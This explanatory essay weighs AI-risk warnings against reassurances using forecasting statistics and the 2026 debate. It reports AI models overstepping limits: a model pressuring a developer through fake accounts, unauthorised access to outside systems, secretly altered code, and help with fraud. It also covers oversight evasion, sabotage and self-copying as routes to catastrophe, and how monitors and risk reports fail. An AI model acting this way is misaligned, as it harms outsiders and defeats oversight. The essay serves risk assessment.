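# Warning and Reassuring the Public About AI Risk: Why the Two Differ in Credibility and Cost

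## Warnings, reassurances and the four ways they can turn out

Some experts warn the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and others say that the risk is small or under control. In September 2026 both messages reached the public within three days. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds AI, called for slower development of the technology in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of rival firms agreed. President Donald Trump replied that talk of AI destroying humanity was a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Among the outside analysts interviewed for ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), some thought a catastrophe likely unless the industry adopts adequate safeguards, and others called the idea vague and far-fetched. Such a catastrophe has never happened, so listeners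 have no past rate to consult, and few can examine the systems themselves.

A *warning* is a statement that a harm is likely enough to justify precautions now. The harm need not be probable. A doctor who orders a scan because a lump has a one-in-fifty chance of being cancer is giving a warning, even though she expects the scan to come back clear. A *reassurance* is a statement that a risk is low enough to need no further precautions. Both depend on how likely the harm is and on what precautions are worth, so two doctors can agree that the chance of cancer is 2 percent and still disagree about whether to order the scan. An expert's reassurance also differs from silence, because it may lead people to drop precautions they might have taken if they had heard nothing.

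### The four outcomes and their ratios

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether a forecaster warns and whether the harm occurs. Weather and flood services set these out in a two-by-two table. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* gives the version for flood alarms. In the imaginary example below, a flood office watches 200 days of heavy rain, warns on 20, and stays quiet or gives the all-clear on the other 180.

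| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 8 hits | 12 false alarms | 20 |
| **No warning, or a reassurance** | 2 misses | 178 correct all-clears | 180 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that are not followed by harm, here 12 of 20, or 60 percent. The *probability of detection* is the share of harms that came after a warning, here 8 of 10 (8 hits and 2 misses), or 80 percent. Both figures describe the same office over the same 200 days, so a critic who says that most of its warnings were false alarms and a defender who says that it warned of four floods in five are both right.

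Real warning services can have high false alarm rates. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74 percent of American tornado warnings in the five years before its publication were false alarms. The figure comes from the National Weather Service, which uses a strict standard and counts a warning as false unless a tornado touches down inside the warned area before the warning expires.

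Counting how often a speaker is right is a poor way to judge them when the harm is rare. The flood office is right on 186 days out of 200, or 93 percent. An office that never warned at all would be right on 190, or 95 percent, and would miss every flood. Meteorologists had this problem in 1884 with the tornado forecasts of John Finley of the US Army's Signal Corps. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the counts: 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6 percent of the time, and a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

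Yet Finley's forecasts were informative. A tornado followed 28 percent of his tornado forecasts and under 1 percent of his forecasts of no tornado, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Anyone who stopped listening because 72 percent of the warnings failed would have ignored useful information. The rarer the harm, the better someone who habitually reassures scores on a simple count of correct statements.

An office can always cut its false alarms by warning less often. Suppose the flood office warns only on the 8 most threatening days, and floods come on 5 of them. The false alarm ratio drops from 60 to about 38 percent, even though the forecasters know no more about rivers than before. The office gives nine fewer false alarms but fails to warn of three more floods, so its probability of detection drops from 80 to 50 percent.

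Neither ratio measures how often reassurances prove wrong. That rate is the misses divided by the total for their row, here 2/180, or about 1 percent. Finley's table allows the same calculation, 23/2,703, because it counts every forecast of no tornado. Nobody can do this for modern tornado warnings. Glahn (2005) noted that their table "is not complete", because nobody knows how many times forecasters were right not to warn. Public statements about AI have the same gap, because a correct reassurance leaves no event to count.

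### Three complaints under one name

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy shouts that a wolf is attacking the flock when he knows there is none. When a wolf does come, nobody believes him. The Greek moral is about liars, but the English idiom now covers false alarms of every kind. People who accuse AI experts of "crying wolf" may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the speaker is lying and does not believe the warning. Hendershott (2026) uses the fable in this original sense in *The Boy Who Cried AI* and argues that people whose leaders constantly lie to them lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood. Evidence for this charge, such as private messages or conduct at odds with the warning, has to show what the speaker believed at the time. Whether the harm arrived does not matter, because Aesop's boy would have been lying even if, unknown to him, a wolf had been nearby.

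Critics may mean that the speaker was sincere but had the odds wrong. Ball (2026) makes this charge in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, writing that people who work in AI are not gurus and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Showing this requires a record of enough claims, each clear enough to check.

A warning of an unlikely event can also be justified even though the event did not happen. A forecaster who correctly says 10 percent will see nothing happen nine times out of ten. Even ten such warnings about unrelated dangers have a 35 percent chance of all passing without the event. One quiet outcome is therefore very weak evidence about who judged the odds better. If a rival had put the chance at 1 percent, the forecaster expected quiet with probability 0.90 and the rival with probability 0.99, so the outcome favours the rival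 by a factor of only 1.1. People can abuse this defence, so it works only for those who put the probability on record beforehand, not for a speaker who announced that disaster was coming and later said the chance was only ever 10 percent.

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) compares the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade with older forecasts of doom. H. G. Wells wrote that the end of life "cannot be evaded", and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Both claimed certainty, so a decade or two without catastrophe was enough to make them look wrong. A decade without catastrophe would not refute a 10 percent estimate in the same way. Mueller's examples do bear on how far to trust a distinguished person's sense of doom when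 no data support it, and it is fair to put that question to whoever produced the 10 percent estimate.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull The Plug, mixes all three complaints. Jones accuses technology executives of "disinformation", lists their failed predictions, and attacks an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, of a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years or so. Among the failed predictions, Bill Gates said that spam would be gone in two years and Elon Musk that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Both were promises of good things, so they are not false alarms, though they may show that technology executives forecast badly. Jones has a stronger case in objecting that journalists repeated the extinction numbers and seldom asked what they were based on.

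Ordinary listeners also disagree about what a false alarm is. Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone, within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county, and asked them to describe one. About 41 percent described a justified alert for weather that did not arrive. Another 35 percent described an unjustified alert, with explanations ranging from a spotter's honest mistake to "they lied to us". About 7 percent thought of a siren test or a malfunction. The exact shares are uncertain because the response rate was only 11 percent and the sample overrepresented women, white people and over-65s. Still, the split is wide enough that when someone says "that was a false alarm" after a quiet night, some of the audience will think the warning was reasonable and others will take the statement as an admission that it was not.

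### Calibration and credibility

*Calibration* is how closely a speaker's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about 30 of them. *Credibility* is how much a listener changes belief or behaviour because a particular speaker said something. A speaker can have either without the other, because calibration depends on the speaker's record and credibility depends on the audience.

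If an office announces a 10 percent chance of flooding on each of 50 days and floods come on 5 of them, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But residents who hear each forecast as "there will be a flood" count 45 false alarms and stop moving their cars.

People can also find a source more credible than its record justifies. When Trainor and colleagues asked how frequent false tornado alarms were locally, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, about 65 percent of people answered 1 or 2, although in most of their areas more than half of the warnings had been false by the official count. Once the analysis allowed for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict the answers, but people who trusted local weather providers more reported fewer false alarms. The link with trust was weak, and it could run in either direction, since people who notice few false alarms have more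 reason to trust. Tornado warnings at the time also gave no probabilities, so the study did not test calibration in the strict sense.

Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gave a 1.8 percent chance of a tornado for each of Finley's 2,803 forecasts would have been almost exactly calibrated, but would not have helped anyone decide when to take shelter.

Warnings and reassurances differ in the evidence they need, how listeners treat them and what happens when they are wrong. One plausible route to disaster can justify a warning, while a reassurance has to cover every route that matters. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC11 that he had yet to see a compelling argument for how an AI catastrophe could happen. That is a reason to doubt a warning, but it isn't enough to justify a reassurance. Listeners may also give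 an alarming claim and a calming one unequal weight, even when the same expert makes both. A false alarm wastes precautions and perhaps some trust, while a false reassurance leaves people exposed to a harm they might have prepared for.

### Why AI is harder than weather

Meteorologists can score their forecasts because tornadoes happen often, but there is no series of AI catastrophes to score forecasts against. In the example of the forecaster who says 10 percent and the rival who says 1 percent, it would take about 20 comparable periods without a catastrophe, or two centuries if each period is a decade, for the evidence to favour the rival by 7 to 1.

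Some AI warnings have nearer dates. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own) could be capable of taking over the entire internet, with damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Because he was worried about what such a swarm could do, the absence of an attack by then would not show that he was mistaken. A tornado warning is easier to judge because it covers a specific area and hour, so by the next morning everyone can agree on which box of the table it belongs in.

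AI risk also differs from a tornado, which takes the same path whether or not anyone warns of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern the technology, and rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds. If so, a warning that leads developers to add safeguards may prevent the harm it described and then be counted as a false alarm. A reassurance can become false by persuading people to drop the precautions that had made it true.

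Some of the people who warn about AI also differ from weather forecasters in that they help create the danger they warn about. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company is winning the race that the September essay deplores and is preparing to sell shares to the public. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) adds that an extinction warning can also advertise the technology's power. Reassurers have interests too. Jensen Huang, who according to ABC News has described the risks as overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI systems run on. Ball concludes that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Outsiders have less of a stake in the industry, but they usually know less about what the newest systems do.

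## Deciding when a risk is likely enough to warn about

A warning can be right even when the harm is improbable, so anyone deciding whether to issue one needs to know how improbable is too improbable. Weather forecasters answer this with the *cost-loss model*. Suppose that precautions cost C and would avert a loss L, and that the harm has probability p. People who take precautions pay C whatever happens. People who do nothing lose L if the harm comes, which costs them pL on average. Precautions are the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, which means when

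p > C/L

C/L is the *warning threshold*, the lowest probability at which a warning does more good than harm. L includes only the loss that precautions would prevent. If a flood would ruin $100,000 of property and sandbags would save $20,000 of it, L is $20,000.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, put dollar figures on Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose $10 by leaving work for an hour, responding to a shout costs $60. A wolf that takes three $200 sheep costs $600. The response costs 10 percent of the loss, so an honest boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is more than 10 percent, even though up to nine in ten of his shouts may be false alarms. Some real ratios are lower. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, cite research that put the cost of flood precautions at about 2 percent of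 the damage they can avoid, so a 2 percent chance of flooding is enough for a warning.

### How many false alarms are worth it

If an attack does a hundred times as much harm as an alarm, the threshold for warning is 1 percent, and it is worth tolerating up to 99 false alarms for each real attack. When the chance of an attack is exactly 1 percent, the village only breaks even, because a hundred alarms do as much harm as the one attack they prevent. A sensible shepherd would also warn of likelier attacks, so a smaller share of all his alarms would be false. In Roulston and Smith's simplest case, where forecasts of every probability are equally common, just under 50 percent of alarms are false at a 1 percent threshold.

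On this argument, it is a mistake to demand that experts warn only when the danger is beyond doubt. But the argument assumes that the people who hear the alarm weigh a false alarm against a missed wolf in the same way as the person who raises it. Suppose a missed wolf is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd, because the flock is his living, but only 10 times as bad for his neighbours, who own few sheep and have their own work to do. If an alarm has a 1 percent chance of being real, a neighbour who answers it loses ten times as much as he saves on average. The shepherd may therefore be right to raise a twentieth false alarm, and the neighbours right to stay at home. Nobody then comes for the twenty-first, even if there is a wolf and nobody has lied or misjudged the odds.

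*Predictability and economic value*, which is about weather forecasts, treats the ratio as a property of each user, so the same forecast can be valuable to one person and useless to another. Compliance also depends on how accurate the alarm is. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an authority and an evacuee with separate costs. In its worked example, the evacuee always obeys if the alarm is 90 percent accurate, but the outcome changes at lower accuracies.

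A speaker can avoid part of this problem by stating the probability and letting each listener apply their own threshold. Roulston and Smith point out that a warning without a probability relies on an unstated guess about the audience's costs. An experiment by Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, supports giving the number. Volunteers played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fee or risk losing 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, and others saw only a recommendation based on the same probability. In the version with a 75-token fee, most people without a forecast took the risk. When the odds justified paying, people who saw the probability paid 88 percent of the time, against 62 percent for those who saw only the recommendation. Wrong forecasts made both groups less willing to act on later ones, but the effect was larger for those who saw only recommendations.

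These volunteers played for small sums and saw a result after every round. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online fable, describes a less patient audience. The boy says each time that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf, but the villagers hear "wolf". When they find none on the first day, they call him an alarmist. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. A reader replied that the villagers have misunderstood the boy if he says there is a 5 percent chance. But if he shouts "wolf" whenever he puts the chance at 5 percent or more, the reader argued, they have good reason to ignore him, as people ignore car alarms that go off too easily.

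### Adding the cost of lost credibility

If a false alarm makes people less likely to respond next time, the speaker should count that loss when deciding whether to warn. Let r be the share of people who respond now, d the fall in that share after a false alarm, and V the value of future warnings if everyone responded to them. A false alarm then reduces the value of future warnings by dV, in addition to wasting precautions. The table gives the total loss from each outcome.

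| | Harm comes | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Warn** | rC + (1 − r)L | rC + dV |
| **Stay silent** | L | 0 |

Weighting each column by its probability gives the average cost of warning and of silence. Warning is cheaper when the loss it averts, prL, exceeds the precautions, rC, plus the expected damage to credibility, (1 − p)dV. Rearranged, the condition is

p > (rC + dV) / (rL + dV)

As an invented example, take C = 1, L = 100, r = 0.8 and dV = 1, so that the damage a false alarm does to future protection equals the cost of one full round of precautions. The threshold is 1.8/81, or about 2.2 percent instead of 1 percent, and the village should now put up with 44 false alarms per attack instead of 99. The threshold depends heavily on dV, and rises to 12 percent if a false alarm does ten times as much damage.

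If false alarms don't reduce credibility, dV is zero, r cancels out and the threshold returns to C/L, because when fewer people respond, a warning's cost and benefit shrink in the same proportion. A speaker whom few people heed therefore has no reason, on that ground alone, to wait until a danger is more likely before warning about it.

Roulston and Smith found much larger effects when they let the response depend on how often a forecaster's warnings fail. They assumed that more people respond when the forecaster sets a higher threshold, since fewer of the warnings are then false alarms. With C/L at 1 percent and an audience only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold was about 30 percent. Raising the threshold from 1 to 30 percent increases the response from about 40 to 79 percent on their formula, and cut total costs by more than half. The illustration above gives a 30 percent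 threshold only if dV is about 33, which means that each false alarm destroys future protection worth a third of the loss at stake.

In another version of Roulston and Smith's model, the best threshold was 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. They suggest that imperfect compliance might justify a threshold that otherwise looks far too high. But they chose the response curves for convenience and describe the real relationship as poorly understood. Raising the threshold also helped little, saving less than 5 percent, when confident forecasts were rare and listeners were so intolerant of false alarms that they acted only on near-certainties.

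Silence can cost credibility too. In the flood model of Sawada and colleagues, public trust falls after a miss as well as after a false alarm, and it rises after a hit. Suppose a miss costs mV in future protection. The speaker pays this only by staying silent when the harm comes, so it makes warning more attractive, and the threshold becomes

(rC + dV) / (rL + dV + mV)

If mV is 20, the threshold in the illustration falls from 2.2 to 1.8 percent. It returns to 1 percent only if a miss damages credibility 99 times as much as a false alarm. The multiple is that large because, at a 1 percent chance of harm, always warning produces 99 false alarms for every miss that staying silent would produce. For a catastrophe that nobody survives, mV is zero because there are no later warnings to weaken.

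### What people want from an alarm

*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), a laboratory experiment, gives reason to doubt the answers the public would give if asked how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a miss. The researchers gave 207 people at the University of Arkansas, most of them students, $25 each and told them they would lose $20 of it if a computer drew a black ball. Protection cost $5, so the break-even probability was 25 percent. Without an alarm, people behaved fairly sensibly. When the chance of a black ball was 10 percent, 13 percent of them bought protection, and when it was 30 percent, 70 percent did. About 29 percent started buying at a chance of 15 percent or less. That can be reasonable for people who especially dislike large losses, and for them C/L is too high a threshold.

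The researchers then offered hints about the colour of the ball. Each hint came from a cartoon gremlin picked at random from a group. Honest gremlins told the truth, a second kind always said "black", and a third always said "white". Participants knew how many of each kind were in the group, so they could work out how often the hints would raise a false alarm or miss a black ball. They said how much they would pay for a hint.

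The value of a hint depends on how common black balls are. When black balls are rare, most draws are safe, so there are many chances for a false alarm and few for a miss. At a 10 percent chance of black, each extra percentage point on the false alarm rate (here the share of safe draws that set off an alarm) should lower the value of a hint by 4.5 cents, and each extra point on the miss rate should lower it by 1.5 cents. At a 50 percent chance, the drop should be 2.5 cents for false alarms and 7.5 cents for misses.

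Participants instead reacted about equally to the two kinds of error at every probability. When the chance of a black ball was 10 or 20 percent, they offered on average about 61 cents too much for hints whose only errors were false alarms. Ugarov and colleagues tested several explanations, including dislike of risk and mistakes in updating beliefs, but none accounted for the whole pattern. They favor the explanation that many people count the dishonest gremlins without considering which way they lie. When every gremlin was honest, only 5 percent of people bought protection after a "white" hint. The share was 28 percent when the group also included gremlins that always say "black", even though a "white" hint could still only have come from an honest one.

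People may therefore ask for a sensitive alarm and later resent it. Ugarov and colleagues suggest that a smoke alarm that never misses a fire may seem like a good purchase at first, but not after its owner has lived with it for a year. They did not test this, because participants did not learn between rounds how their choices had turned out, but they mention a case where a crew did lose patience. Before the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, someone had switched off its general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at night.

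The experiment used small stakes and probabilities of 5 percent or more, so its results cannot establish what the threshold for a national emergency should be. They do suggest that "would you rather be safe than sorry?" is a poor question to ask the public, since many people will answer without considering separately how much harm each of the two errors would do.

### Tiny probabilities and mounting costs

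The cost-loss argument can seem to let a speaker justify endless alarms about extremely unlikely disasters, because if L is large enough, C/L falls below any probability, however small.

To apply the threshold, the speaker needs some basis for estimating p. Suppose the threshold is one in 100,000, and the evidence cannot distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million. The speaker then does not know which side of the threshold the risk is on. A large L does not resolve this uncertainty, and the speaker has a stronger case for research than for an alarm.

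Credibility also limits how low the threshold can go if the speaker may later have to warn of something equally bad. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of having to do so, and a false alarm now would cut the later response by 5 percentage points. Then dV is 0.05 × 0.1 × L, or 0.005L. With r at 0.8, the threshold cannot fall below about 0.6 percent, however large L is and even if the precautions are free. A speaker who ignores this limit and warns about everything reaches the extreme case in Roulston and Smith's model, where the threshold is zero, warnings are constant and nobody responds. If no later danger could be as bad, credibility matters less and the minimum threshold drops towards zero.

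A speaker who applies the formula to one alarm at a time can also miss how costs add up. A village that can spare an hour's work once a month cannot spare it every day, so C rises with each alarm. The first precaution against a wolf leaves fewer sheep for a second one to save, so the second has a smaller L. The speaker should compare the extra cost of each new precaution with the extra loss it would avert, given what people are already doing.

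The reader who mentioned car alarms also compared global risks to a village with many boys crying wolf, each giving a different percentage. If villagers do not keep track of who said what, one boy's false alarm makes all the others less credible. Each boy bears only part of that damage, and if he counts only his own part, he will set his threshold for warning too low.

### What the warning asks for

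Nobody can estimate C until someone specifies the precaution. A forum discussion called *Should we cry "wolf"?* asks whether to raise the alarm about a wolf the size of a chihuahua. The person asking worries that villagers will expect a large wolf and feel deceived, but also that people who ignore a small wolf will go on to ignore a bigger one. One reply recommends dropping the fable and instead proposing a specific action and analysing its likely effects. That advice fits the cost-loss model, because a small threat may justify a minor precaution, such as mending a fence, but not a call to arms.

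One example is Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. One precaution he proposed was for each leading company to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Another was to slow down. The table below compares a year of such evaluation with a six-week delay at every leading company, assuming the takeover would cause $200 billion in damage. Only the rough scale of the damage comes from Amodei, and the other figures are assumptions chosen to show the method.

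| Precaution | Cost (C) | Loss averted (L) | Threshold (C/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside each company | $0.2 billion | $50 billion | 0.4% |
| Six-week delay | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |

On these figures, someone who puts the chance of the takeover at 3 percent should call for evaluators and oppose the delay. Two experts can agree on 3 percent and still appear to be on opposite sides, one warning and the other reassuring, because they have different precautions in mind. The case for the delay is weaker if the evaluators are already at work. If the delay would avert only another $50 billion, its threshold rises to 20 percent.

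Lost credibility matters more for the cheap request. If a false alarm costs $1 billion in future protection and 80 percent of companies respond, the threshold for requesting evaluators rises sevenfold, from 0.4 to 2.8 percent, while the threshold for requesting the delay rises only from 10 to 11 percent. An evaluation that finds nothing probably annoys people less than a needless delay, so $1 billion may be too high for the evaluation and too low for the delay.

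L is harder to estimate than C because it depends on what people do with the precaution. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By that reasoning, a delay then would have averted almost no loss. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, since current models offer far more to study. A critic could accept his probability of disaster but still reject the delay by disputing how much it would reduce the risk.

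Both C and L also depend on who else takes part. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A company that delays alone may fall behind while its rivals keep building what it fears. If all of them delay together, none falls behind and the delay averts more of the danger, so a joint delay has a lower threshold than a solitary one.

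A speaker can lower the threshold for warning further by asking for a precaution that takes effect only under stated conditions. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes blocking the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Companies would bear most of the cost only if they reached those levels unprepared. A reply to the 5 percent parable recommends a similar approach from counter-terrorism, where officials agree in advance what each alert level will require. Amodei calls the other extreme, a complete halt, "infeasible and undesirable", partly because the world would lose the benefits of AI and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. If he is right about those states, a halt would create a new danger in addition to the lost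 benefits.

The companies that would have to act on the warning are like the shepherd's neighbours. They would bear most of the cost of a delay, while the damage from a captured internet would fall on everyone who uses it. If the companies paid the full $10 billion to avert $100 billion in damage, of which they would otherwise suffer only a tenth, their threshold for delaying would be a 100 percent chance of that damage, compared with 10 percent for society as a whole.

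## Deciding how much evidence a reassurance needs

Showing that a risk is low enough to need no further precautions takes more evidence than showing that harm is possible. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network. During the test, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people or organisations, as Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

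One of those runs was enough to show that the model can attack outsiders. If all 43 had been uneventful, they would not have shown that it never will, and neither would any larger number of runs, because that claim covers every future run, including those with prompts, tools and users that no tester has tried.

To turn a demonstration into a warning, a speaker still has to estimate how often similar conditions arise outside the laboratory. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking requests were off, so 9 in 43 is not the rate in ordinary use. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four more kinds of failure, including secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud, all in simulations.

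### What a run of clean tests rules out

Clean tests can put a limit on how often a system fails. If it fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 percent. A system that failed 1 percent of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty, so the result is evidence against rates above 1 percent but doesn't rule out lower ones. If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate just under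 1 percent still means almost 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million clean trials.

A few tests can easily miss even common failures. If each of AISI's runs had an independent 9-in-43 chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing none go wrong.

The rule also depends on conditions that AI testing often fails to meet. The trials must be independent, but testers may reuse one scenario with small changes of wording. If 300 trials are 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the wording never changes the result, they count as only 30 trials and the bound is 10 percent. The trials must also resemble real use. A malicious user will try prompt after prompt until one works, so the failure rate on ordinary prompts does not measure the danger from that user. A new version of a model may also behave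 differently from the one that passed.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic then ran a cruder scan over 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

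Finding the four known cases again is some evidence that the wider search works, since a search that caught only half of such cases would catch all four about 6 percent of the time. But Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of failure may be harder to spot. If testers notice only a share s of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean trials rises to 3/(ns). With half the failures unnoticed, 300 such trials rule out only rates above 2 percent.

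### How far a clean test moves the odds

When a test finds no dangerous flaw in a model, a tester may want to know how likely the model is to have one anyway. That depends on how likely the flaw was before the test and how often the test detects it when it is there. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have the flaw and that the test never reports it in a model without it.

| | Test finds 70% of flaws | Test finds 20% of flaws |
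|---|---|---|
| **Flawed models caught** | 70 | 20 |
| **Flawed models that pass** | 30 | 80 |
| **Sound models that pass** | 900 | 900 |
| **Chance that a model that passed is flawed** | 30/930 = 3.2% | 80/980 = 8.2% |

Both developers can truthfully announce that their model passed, but passing the better test lowers the chance that a model has a flaw from 10 to 3.2 percent, while passing the weaker one lowers it only to 8.2 percent.

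A bad test result usually changes the odds that a model is flawed more than a clean result does. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are flawed, and that a test catches 70 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 900 sound models, which is 45. Of the 115 models it flags, 70 are flawed, so a bad result raises the chance of a flaw from 10 to 61 percent. A clean result lowers it to 3.4 percent.

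A second test helps if it can find flaws the first one missed. In the table's example, a second test that independently finds 70 percent of flaws would leave 9 flawed models among the 909 that passed both, or about 1 percent. If it misses the same flaws as the first, the chance that a passing model is flawed stays at 3.2 percent.

Whether a 3.2 percent chance of a flaw is low enough depends on what the flaw can do and which precautions remain. If one flaw in ten leads to disaster, the chance of disaster is 0.32 percent after the better test and 0.82 percent after the weaker one. In the earlier illustration, placing outside evaluators in every company was worthwhile above 0.4 percent, so only the better test would support a statement that the evaluators are unnecessary.

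People who agree on a test's result often disagree about how many flaws the test would have found. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, it argued that its tests would probably have detected a model with consistently bad aims. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the reliability of that assessment. Redwood also argued that such assessments are not yet critical, because models at Mythos Preview's level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, the reassurance comes almost entirely from the starting estimate of risk rather than from the test. Someone who starts with a 0.1 percent estimate that a model has a flaw will still have a 0.1 percent estimate after a test that could not have detected it.

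Developers can estimate a detection rate by planting flaws in a model and counting how many the testers find. This estimate is probably too high, since people tend to plant flaws they can already imagine.

### How AI developers argue for safety

No company can test every situation, so developers combine tests with arguments about the situations they have not tried. Engineers in nuclear power and rail have long done this with a *safety case*, which gives evidence for each step of an argument that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. For an AI model, the argument may be that the model lacks the ability to cause a given harm, that it has no tendency to cause it, or that safeguards would prevent it.

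The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it cannot do the harmful thing, because then it does not need to be well behaved. This argument weakens as models improve. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered the automation of research. By then, Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of the company's tests of independent work, so the tests could no longer show that a model lacked an ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

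A reassurance based on safeguards can be wrong without anyone noticing, because if nobody exploits a gap in the safeguards, no incident reveals the error. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points to an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic discovered only afterwards.

Anthropic sets out its arguments about its models' tendencies in risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models acting on their own would contribute to a catastrophe. METR and an internal team each published a review of it. The reports now appear every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model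 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), discusses *misalignment* at length. The term roughly means that a model does something a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic lists eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code and copying itself to outside computers. It calculates the risk from the chance of each kind of misalignment, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. In a long critique, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz replies that this formula is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure its parts.

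Much of the argument depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving traces. As evidence, Anthropic cites its models' poor performance on tests that require them to reason without writing their thoughts down or to disguise their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

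Shared assumptions like this can matter more than any single safeguard. Suppose a disaster requires four safeguards to fail, and each fails independently 10 percent of the time. The chance of all four failing is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 5 percent chance that models can evade all four in the same way, the chance of disaster is about 5 percent, or 500 times as high.

Anthropic also has to claim that its list of routes is complete enough. Mowshowitz rejects this claim because a company that has prepared for eight dangers learns little about a ninth it did not foresee. A fairer test would use dangers that the defences' designers had not seen in advance.

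### The "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

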